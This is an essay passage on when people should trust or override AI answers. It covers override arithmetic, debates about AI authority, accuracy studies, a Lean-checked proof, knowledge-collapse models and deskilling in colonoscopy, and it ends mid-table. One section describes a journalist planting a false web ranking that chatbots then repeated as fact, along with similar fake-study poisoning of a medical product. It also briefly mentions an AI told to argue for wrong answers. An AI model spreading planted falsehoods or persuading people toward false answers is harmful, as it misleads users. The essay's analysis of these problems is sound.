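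She should believe the AI in both cases, but she has much more reason to look up the answer when they disagree. They would disagree on about 23 of 100 questions, including four of the five the AI gets wrong. If she looked up only those 23, in a source that is always right, she could raise her accuracy from 95% to 99%.

I think this is the best practical case for the total evidence view, but it only works if the user forms her own opinion. Lange hopes the view will protect professional skills by keeping people involved. But a rule of deferring by default gives a busy doctor little reason to work out the diagnosis herself, and a doctor who never does so will rarely notice when the AI has missed something.

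### When does overriding an AI help?

Sometimes there is nowhere to look up the answer, and the user must either accept what the AI says or overrule it. Let a be the AI's accuracy on a set of yes/no questions. The user catches a share h of the AI's errors and wrongly overturns a share f of its correct answers. Their final accuracy is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

This is higher than a only if the errors caught outnumber the correct answers spoiled, which means that

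h/f > a/(1 − a)

To do better than accepting every answer from an AI that is right 95% of the time, a user must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the user must be more than 4 times as likely. The last column below shows the results for a user who catches half of the errors and wrongly overturns 5% of the correct answers.

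| AI's accuracy alone | h/f must exceed | Accuracy after this user's overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 81.5% |
| 80% | 4 | 86.0% |
| 90% | 9 | 90.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 92.8% |
| 99% | 99 | 94.6% |

This user is fairly good at spotting errors and greatly improves on a mediocre AI's answers. But over 1,000 questions with the 95%-accurate AI, they would correct 25 errors and change about 48 right answers to wrong ones. Overriding the AI improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right.

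The track-record argument is a special case of this condition. If a user's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's and the user goes with their own opinion whenever the two disagree, h is the user's accuracy and f is their error rate. The condition then requires the user to be more accurate than the AI. Someone who is right 80% of the time shouldn't overrule an AI that is right 95% of the time on general judgment alone.

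People may still reasonably override the AI on the questions they know best. Suppose they have direct evidence on one question in ten, like a patient who knows she never took a drug the AI assumed she had taken, and are right 99% of the time on those questions. If they override the AI only on those, their overall accuracy rises from 95% to 95.4%. The gain is small, and it depends on their knowing when they have such evidence.

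Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments give a rough idea of how well people judge when to reject an AI's answer. In Study 1, people who consulted the assistant rejected 20.2% of its faulty answers and 7.3% of its correct ones. Even if everyone who rejected a faulty answer had found the right one, rejecting answers at these rates would have improved their accuracy only if the assistant was right less than about 73% of the time. With a more accurate assistant and the same rejection rates, they would have done better to accept every answer.

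Useful checking therefore gets harder as AI improves. The skill it requires rises steeply, while people get less practice because they see fewer errors. An AI that is 95% accurate gets one in 20 answers wrong, and one that is 99.5% accurate gets one in 200 wrong. The remaining errors are probably harder to spot too, which would also lower h. A person whose checking improves the results of today's system may make its successor's results worse, even if they check just as carefully.

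Like the break-even calculation for the puzzles, this one counts all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose an AI classifies a scan as tumour-free and is correct for 95% of such scans. If missing a tumour is ten times as bad as ordering an unnecessary follow-up test, the bar for overriding the AI drops from 19 to 1.9. A radiologist with a vague suspicion could then be right to order the test, even though the AI is probably correct.

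### Can a language model be an authority at all?

Some philosophers object that accuracy isn't enough. An authority is usually someone who knows or understands more than others, which seems to require beliefs, and most philosophers doubt that language models have any. In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald argues for changing the definition. According to Mizrahi's summary of the proposal in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), deferring to an AI means taking its outputs as indicators of the truth, which is justified if they are reliably connected to what is true. Hauswald isn't recommending blind trust. *Epistemic Deference* (Hauswald, 2018) had already argued, against Zagzebski, that even deferring to a human authority requires an active and critical attitude.

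In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue, by contrast, that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions are. On their view, a person who has properly mastered an AI system can form a hybrid agent with it, and the hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. They do accept that AI can have a weak kind of authority in certain contexts, according to the summary in the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*.

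The two sides disagree partly about words. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, accept that AI may not be an expert but hold that it can still be a source of authority. They see it as a new case in which something might be both a scientific instrument and an expert. The idea of authority without expertise seems right for the narrow question of whether to believe an answer, since people reasonably believe a thermometer even though it has no understanding of fevers. Understanding matters more when a case is unusual, because someone who understands a rule can often see where it stops applying. Researchers don't have to settle whether a particular AI has beliefs to test whether it can do this.

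A harsher charge is that language models produce text without regard for whether it is true. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, calls this "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which differs from lying because a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. Strasser, in *Why a careless use of AI tools*, likewise says that developers don't train language models to consider the truth of their output. Mizrahi concludes that people shouldn't treat such models as authorities.

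Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective by asking why there shouldn't be reliable bullshit machines. A thermometer is reliable without caring about the truth, and developers now train chatbots partly on answers that a computer can verify, so a chatbot can be indifferent to truth in Frankfurt's sense without giving random answers. Wyatt, in *Output first*, proposes judging models by the quality of their output, and Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, thinks people can learn from an indifferent source when they can check the claim themselves. The charge of bullshit is still a useful warning, because a system that has learned to produce plausible text will tend to make plausible mistakes, which are the hardest to catch.

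Mizrahi's other argument is that nobody can hold a language model to account. Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if at least one person accepts responsibility for them. That seems too strong, because someone who has seen an unsigned tide table be right every day for a year has good reason to believe it about tomorrow. But responsibility matters when users can't collect such a record themselves. A hospital that has tested a system and will answer for its failures gives patients a reason to trust the system, which an anonymous website can't do.

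### How reliable are current systems?

Lange thinks few current AI systems qualify as authorities, because an authority must show sustained accuracy in a domain and give users a way to notice when something has gone wrong. Carefully tested medical imaging systems come closest. Published accuracy figures for chatbots vary enormously with the subject and with what the researchers counted.

The best-known figure on news comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, which found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact. The 45% covers problems of all these kinds, so it is not the share of answers that were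 false. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. For example, some assistants still named Francis as pope after Leo XIV had succeeded him.

One wrong answer in five is still bad for a news source. But the journalists tested the assistants in the spring of 2025, and the models have improved a lot since then.

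OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results from a deliberately difficult test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24%, wrong on 75%, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and declined to answer 52%. A ranking by correct answers would put the older model slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI argues that most tests encourage guessing because they give no credit for "I don't know". A user with the same choice as the participants in the film experiments should want to know how often a chatbot is right when it answers, which was about 46% of the time for the newer model and 24% for the older one.

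Specialised products can fail too. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or misleadingly supported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. Their tests date from 2024, so they are better evidence of how far the sellers' assurances could be trusted then than of how reliable the tools are today.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave chatbots descriptions of patients. This appears to be the study behind the last section's finding that people using chatbots did worse than the chatbots alone. Members of the public who used the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases, while the same models working alone named one in 94.9%. But the models alone chose the right kind of care in only 56.3% of cases. So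 even within a single consultation, a chatbot could be excellent at identifying what might be wrong but poor at advising what to do about it.

The newest models do very well on hard academic questions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions from many disciplines on which the best model scored 8% in early 2025. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by September 2026.

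None of these numbers is the accuracy a user should expect on an ordinary question. The exam writers chose questions that were hard for AI, so a score of 74% probably understates how often the model is right about everyday matters. But a high score in mathematics is little help in judging a summary of this morning's news. The most useful test is to ask the model questions from one's own field that one can already answer, although beginners, who most need such a test, are the least able to make one.

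### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics offers a way to accept an AI's answer without relying on its track record. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero. It implies that a known formula very closely approximates the number of primes up to any given size. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

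The proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) was 17 million lines long. Someone who spent ten seconds on each line, for eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to read it, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks.

They could do this because the proof was in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. The author writes the statement to prove, then the steps leading to it. Lean's kernel, a fairly small program, checks that every step follows from the axioms and definitions by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. People who accept the result have to trust the kernel. Somebody also has to confirm that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no extra assumptions. Once the definitions are in place, the statement takes only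 a few lines, so mathematicians can read that part themselves.

In the override calculation, h/f is very large for a proof checker, because it catches practically every faulty proof and rejects practically no sound ones. The AI's reliability then hardly matters. If Claude had produced a thousand bad proofs before this good one, Lean would still have rejected the bad ones and accepted the good one. Verifying a proof therefore differs from trusting the AI that wrote it, because the grounds for believing the proof don't depend on where it came from.

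Most people who now believe the Riemann hypothesis haven't run Lean themselves. They are deferring to the people who did, and they can do so comfortably because others can repeat the check, and some have. Michael Rubinstein confirmed the result with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Few other subjects have anything like this. A programmer can run tests on AI-written code, though the tests may miss a bug, and a lawyer can look up a citation. But no program can certify an explanation of why the First World War began. For questions like that, people still have to rely on the source's track record, or on their own or other people's knowledge.

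### Knowing that it is true and understanding why

If Lean verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, we would know that the hypothesis is true, but not necessarily why. Jäger describes understanding as grasping the connections between the parts of a complex whole, which includes seeing how much each reason contributes. A mathematician who knew only that Lean had accepted the proof could drop the "if" from the many theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". But she couldn't say which idea makes the proof work, whether it would also solve a related problem, or what would go wrong if she changed one of the assumptions.

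Reading every line might not help much. Someone could confirm that every move in a chess game was legal without seeing why White won. Mathematicians faced a milder form of this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases and prove that four colours are enough for any map. Many people accepted the theorem but were disappointed with the proof because it gave them so little insight.

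A shorter proof can make understanding easier. On November 25 a 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof appeared, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too. At ten seconds a line, it would take less than a month to read. It did not make the theorem any truer than it was on November 21, so anyone who values the shorter version must want something besides knowing that the theorem is true.

Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* discusses remarks by the mathematician Terence Tao and argues that an answer is fragile if people can't survey the steps that led to it. Somebody very skilled has to check it, and checking gets harder as people understand less of the surrounding field. A proof in Lean isn't itself fragile, but people could become less able to choose the next question or to notice that a formal statement doesn't match what they meant.

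The difference also affects where preemption is appropriate. Jäger argues that it suits authorities who pass on true beliefs but not those who help people understand. Teachers normally want pupils to see which of their own reasons were good and where the others went wrong, and pupils can't do this if they have set all those reasons aside and adopted the teacher's conclusion. As Popowicz explains, Zagzebski thinks that when people can't have both, they should prefer having more true beliefs to having beliefs that reflect all their own reasons.

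Whether it is reasonable to take an AI's word depends on what someone wants to know and why. The philosopher Ernest Sosa distinguishes practical questions, on which people defer to get useful information, from humanistic questions about values, on which they want to see the answer for themselves. Kallestrup and Cavasin (2025), in *Epistemic Deferral, Gnoseology and Intellectual Ethics*, find this too simple, since people can want first-hand understanding of practical matters and can defer on humanistic ones. For example, a patient who needs the right dose of a medicine tonight can take it on trust and lose nothing that matters to her. If a pharmacology student takes the same figure on trust, she knows the correct dose for this patient but still can't work out the dose for the next one.

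## What happens when many people rely on the same AI answers?

A patient who takes a dose of medicine on trust relies on other people having checked it. Researchers tried different doses, others repeated the trials, doctors reported side effects, and editors compared the results before printing a number in a reference book. Many of the facts a society accepts were checked in a similar way. In *Beyond Tools*, Chen (2025) calls the systems through which people create, share and validate knowledge "epistemic infrastructure". Most people never inspect it. They hear the same advice from a doctor, a pharmacist and a leaflet, and reasonably take the agreement as a sign that the advice is right.

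Agreement is weak evidence if everyone got the claim from the same place. Suppose people take turns choosing between two answers. Each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, can see earlier choices but not earlier clues, and follows their own clue if the evidence is tied. If the first two people choose the same answer, the third should copy them even if her own clue disagrees, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after her should do the same, so from then on the choices reveal nothing new. The first two are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they disagree, their choices cancel out and the next two people start over. About 16% of groups therefore settle on the wrong answer, however large they are.

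Economists call it an information cascade when people copy those before them instead of following their own clues. Copying is reasonable for each person because it works better than relying on their own clue. But even if a thousand people each have a clue, the group uses only the first few.

### The jury example

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority can be far more reliable than its members. If 101 people judge a yes/no question independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is wrong only about once in 77,000 questions, because at least 51 people have to be wrong on the same question.

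If all 101 people instead repeat one AI that is right 95% of the time, each of them is right much more often. But the majority is right only 95% of the time, because 101 copies of an answer contain no more information than one.

The group loses most of its advantage well before everyone copies the AI. The table is based on the assumption that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to people's own.

| People copying the AI | Average person is right | Majority is right |
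|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | over 99.99% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 99.7% |
| 30 | 77.4% | 97.1% |
| 40 | 79.9% | 95.1% |
| 101 | 95.0% | 95.0% |

With 40 people copying, 51 of the other 61 would have to be right to outvote a wrong AI, which almost never happens.

The obvious reply is that human judgments are rarely independent either. People read the same newspapers and fall for the same tempting mistakes. According to Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the errors of human forecasters typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. When n people's estimates are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging them is about as good as averaging

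n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. For 101 people and a correlation of 0.2, that is only about five. Five independent people who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 84% of the time, which is worse than the AI. The comparison is rough, since the formula applies to averages and not to votes, but it suggests that the jury example greatly exaggerates what a real crowd would lose by copying a good AI.

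### Do different AI systems make different mistakes?

Using different chatbots can restore some independence only if they make different mistakes. Spiro tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, consulting all three is like consulting 1.2 independent models. The Metaculus community was also more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model, although the models are old and were given only each question's title and background.

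*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. So as models improve, a second chatbot may become less useful for catching the first one's mistakes.

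*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that such findings depend on how much agreement one should expect, since models may agree because they all succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting only cases where both models were wrong. But some wrong answers are more tempting than others, for people too, so models can easily agree more often than they would by choosing at random.

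It isn't clear that these shared errors have spread to people. Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, and found that people's forecasts didn't move towards the models' forecasts any more than moving towards the truth would explain. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled. Some evidence also suggests that the influence went the other way. Before ChatGPT, human errors across five topics already resembled the models' errors, which the models may have learned from human writing.

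Specialised AI systems that learn from different sources may reduce shared errors. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a theoretical model in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* to show that replacing such systems with a single global one worsens learning on at least one topic.

### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Copying AI answers may also affect what there is to copy later. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024), an early formal statement of this worry, represents everything there is to know as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails.

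In each of 100 rounds, 25 simulated people decide whether to learn from the whole curve, learn more easily from an AI that covers only the middle, or not learn at all. They choose based on how much each source has recently improved public knowledge, an estimate of the curve made from the last 100 things people learned. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives, assumes existing public knowledge is all there is, and searches only within that range.

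Peterson measures the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the distance is 0.09 when AI costs the same as other learning, 0.22 when AI is 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when it is 50% cheaper. AI does harm here just by making some knowledge cheaper, without producing any false statements.

The damage is much smaller if people quickly notice that rare knowledge has become valuable, or if the AI leaves out only the most extreme ideas. Without new generations, public knowledge loses some rare ideas but doesn't keep getting worse. Peterson's standard AI omits more than 40% of the distribution of knowledge, which seems to underestimate current chatbots. They can describe many obscure views when asked, though people have to know there is something to ask for.

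### The Acemoglu model

People in Peterson's model learn a narrower range of things. In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, they stop making the effort to learn. The model rests on four assumptions:

- A good decision requires general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and knowledge of the particular case, such as this patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is worthless on its own.
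- The effort of learning produces both kinds. People benefit from what they learn about their own case, but their contribution to general knowledge mostly helps others, so they ignore it when deciding how hard to try.
- AI gives advice about the particular case and adds nothing to general knowledge.
- General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

A programmer with a strange bug might once have worked out the cause and posted it on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site. With a chatbot, she fixes the bug faster but doesn't post the solution, so the next programmer with the same bug can't find it there.

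Let X be the stock of general knowledge, c what people add to it in each period, and d how fast the world changes. The stock in the next period is

1 / (d + 1/(X + c))

Suppose d is 1 and X is 1/2. If people add 1/2 each period, the stock stays at 1/2. If they add nothing, it falls to 1/3, then 1/4, then 1/5. As it falls, people understand less of the background, so learning about their own case becomes less useful and they make even less effort.

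Whether general knowledge collapses depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. The threshold in the model is an elasticity of 4, meaning that a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 4%. If people respond less sharply, more accurate AI reduces society's general knowledge but does not make it collapse. If they respond more sharply, there is a tipping point, and a society that starts with less general knowledge than this ends up with none, while others keep most of theirs. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy every society loses all its general knowledge.

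An elasticity of 4 is high. Most estimates of how working hours respond to pay are below 1, though people may find it easier to stop learning than to stop working. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured the elasticity this model depends on.

Several other things can prevent collapse. Professions can require training whether or not it benefits the trainee, and better sharing lets each person's effort add more to general knowledge. If AI produces general knowledge itself, the stock of that knowledge can't fall to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can do this where a computer can check the results, as in board games and formal proofs, but they expect less of it where checking is slow or costly.

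People can also keep some ability to correct the AI. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox, the finding that copying others needn't make a population better off on average, even when it is easier than learning for oneself. The paradox persisted when people could learn from an AI that tracked the population's average, but disappeared when people could override the AI and learn for themselves after a copied answer failed.

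### How believable is it?

The assumption that advice is worthless without general knowledge is hard to accept. A patient who takes the right tablet gets better even if she knows no pharmacology. In the model, the AI's advice stays as accurate as ever while society collapses, but people can't use it. Kallel and El Louadi give a simplified version in which the advice gets worse because the AI draws on the same shrinking stock of human knowledge. That danger seems more realistic, but it would be smaller if AI learned to make discoveries in most fields.

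Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model's cohorts are identical and never overlap, so it has no older people who pass on what they know and no one who learns more eagerly than others.

Some evidence supports the first step of the mechanism. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may have moved the same reasoning into private chats, where the knowledge still exists but the public can't read it. Or they may have used the time they saved to work on harder problems and published those results. The decline is consistent with both explanations.

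The model's policy advice is less persuasive than its warning. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes a temporary moratorium on AI that gives personalised recommendations, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. The cap would require a regulator to make medical advice worse for today's patients to protect a stock of knowledge that nobody knows how to measure. Kallel and El Louadi call this politically infeasible and would rather improve the ways people pool and verify what they know.

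### The hot-dog champion

AI systems can also pick up falsehoods and repeat them to many people as facts. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, planted one deliberately, as he describes in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He posted an article on his personal website that ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, putting himself first and citing an invented contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the ranking as fact.

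Chatbots that search the web build their answers from the pages they find, and hardly anyone else had written about this subject. Germain expects AI to do well on Plato's main ideas because many sources agree about them. He found the same trick used on more serious subjects, including a medical product whose good reviews came from a fake study a company had put online.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a rival article ranking herself first, but the AI still named Germain. He thinks this was probably because other pages now mentioned his claim, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false.

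The companies responded, and Gizmodo later found that Google's answer no longer named any hot-dog champions and that ChatGPT no longer named Germain. But Google's AI summary now attributed the discovery to "a recent study", when the source was a journalist's prank.

The loop closes when somebody publishes the AI's answer and a later AI finds that page as well. *RAG Collapse* (2026) notes that software for detecting AI-written text wouldn't help if a person wrote the article using facts from a chatbot. Nobody seems to have shown this happening with the hot-dog claim, but a similar loop has occurred without AI. In 2008, as a joke, an American student wrote on Wikipedia that the coati, a relative of the raccoon, was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". Newspapers repeated the name, and Wikipedia later cited one of them as its source.

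AI makes such loops easier to start and harder to notice, since someone who reads a single confident answer can't tell that it rests on one man's website. Stricter checks on what enters shared archives would help. In simulations in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026), these checks prevented most of the loops in which people's skills, the archives and the AI models make each other worse.

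### Does AI make ideas more alike?

When many people use the same AI to generate ideas, their work probably becomes more alike. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories, some of them with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the less creative writers gained most, so each writer had a reason to take the help. But those stories were also more similar to one another, which gave readers of the whole collection less variety.

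Meneses's *Research Highlights Benefits of AI Literacy and Questioning Outputs* describes an MIT study of 54 people in which those who wrote essays with ChatGPT produced more uniform writing than those who used a search engine or no tool. The study is small, but it is consistent with a finding by Wenger and Kenett, quoted by Kim and colleagues, that different language models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than different people's do. Switching to another chatbot may therefore restore little of the lost variety.

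Similar wording doesn't necessarily mean similar beliefs, but AI can also influence beliefs. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, in which writing with an opinionated AI assistant shifted people's own views. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) raises the concern that a few companies could decide which viewpoints circulate, much as broadcasters once did.

A range of views is most valuable when people are still looking for an answer, because a group that starts from one idea will explore less than a group that starts from fifty. It doesn't help with settled facts, such as the boiling point of water.

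### When AI corrects false beliefs

An AI that many people consult can also spread the truth. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants explained the theory and their evidence for it, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to talk them out of it. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated one misleading and none false.

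The AI gave these people specific evidence against their own arguments, so they weren't simply deferring to it. No team of human experts could do this on the same scale. But the researchers had told the AI to argue for the truth. Jones and colleagues told their AI to argue for wrong answers in many conversations, and it also changed plenty of minds.

AI can also give people access to expertise they lack. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support agents resolved problems faster with an AI assistant, and the less experienced agents gained most. An AI that spreads general knowledge like this has the opposite effect from the damage the Acemoglu model predicts. But the assistant had learned partly from the conversations of the company's best agents, so when the products change, somebody will have to work out the new answers before it can pass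 them on.

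## Does relying on AI weaken skills people already have?

New answers for AI to pass on must come from people who can still do the work without it. Deskilling, the loss of a skill through disuse, could leave fewer of them. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, explains that each decision to hand a task to AI may be reasonable, but together those decisions remove the practice that maintained the skill. In a US survey described in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

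### How a skill could decline

The most obvious cause of skill loss is lack of practice. Autopilots do much of the flying on airliners, so researchers have studied the effect in pilots. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, cites a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues in which pilots had lost some of the skills they rarely practised, especially mental ones such as navigating and remembering procedures. That is a bad sign for chatbot users, since chatbots mostly take over mental work.

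People may also become less persistent. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest that after a chatbot has answered several questions in seconds, people expect problems to take less time. Solving one without the chatbot then feels like more work than it used to, so they are more tempted to ask it again. They might still have the skill but not bother to use it.

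Finally, people may misjudge what they can do. Someone who never tries a problem alone doesn't find out whether they could have solved it, and may give up on problems within their reach. People can also overestimate themselves. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites experiments in which people overestimated how well they had done on logic problems with ChatGPT, even though it had raised their scores.

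These causes probably work at different speeds. Experienced people usually take months or years to forget a skill, but their willingness to make an effort can change in minutes and may recover just as quickly.

### Doctors who lost their AI assistant

The best-known evidence that relying on AI weakens skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths. Some growths are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. An AI system can analyze the video and mark possible growths on the screen. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

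*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. Afterwards, the clinics used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

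Before they started using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it, but its size is very uncertain.

If the AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is a poor explanation. The doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, and because the clinics had become much busier, the number of unaided procedures dropped only from 795 to 648. The second figure excludes the first 100 procedures at each clinic after the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when the AI was off. A missed adenoma is just as dangerous whatever the reason, but a hospital could probably restore attention more easily than a forgotten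 skill.

### What a before-and-after comparison can't rule out

Anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop in the detection rate. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which left the clinics with more room for patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. If the new patients were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even with doctors looking as carefully as before. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference to the result, but the researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients had a colonoscopy.

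The results with the AI switched on give some reason to suspect that the patients differed between the two periods. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about eight points. If nothing else had changed, the doctors using AI should have reached about 36%. Either their skills had declined by more than the AI could make up for, or there were fewer adenomas to find. However, the gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance, and AI may help less than those trials suggest. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) mentions a later trial in ordinary practice that found no benefit.

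The fall also varied a lot between clinics. The later rates below follow from the counts that Budzyń and colleagues give.

| Clinic | Detection before | Detection after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −1 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −4 |

Rates fell most at the two clinics where they started highest. Some of that is probably regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This explains the differences between the clinics better than it explains why rates fell at all four, unless the clinics' results as a group happened to be unusually good that autumn. The results also depend heavily on five of the 19 doctors, who account for about two-thirds of the missing detections.

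*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports another objection, that doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, which would be unlikely if they had lost skill. This objection is less convincing. Advanced adenomas are usually larger and easier to see, so a less careful doctor would miss small adenomas first. The doctors also found only about 90 advanced adenomas across both periods, too few to reveal a moderate decline.

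The study most needed a group of similar clinics that didn't introduce AI, to show how much detection would have fallen anyway. Budzyń and colleagues themselves call for randomised trials.

A longer study from Japan found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving when they worked without AI, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, presents these results as reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

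The Japanese study also lacked a group of doctors who never used AI, so it can't show whether its participants would have improved even more without it. Still, it makes a rapid and general loss of skill look unlikely. In both studies the doctors regularly worked without AI, so neither shows what would happen to doctors who always worked with it.

### Fractions with and without a chatbot

Liu and colleagues avoided the problem of changing patients by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments. In the first, people did 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had already been given the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The whole session took about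 13 minutes. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

The second experiment repeated this with a short test at the start, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table shows how people did on the last three questions, after they lost access to the AI. The final column is the number solved divided by the number not skipped.

| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Solved when attempted |
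|---|---|---|---|---|
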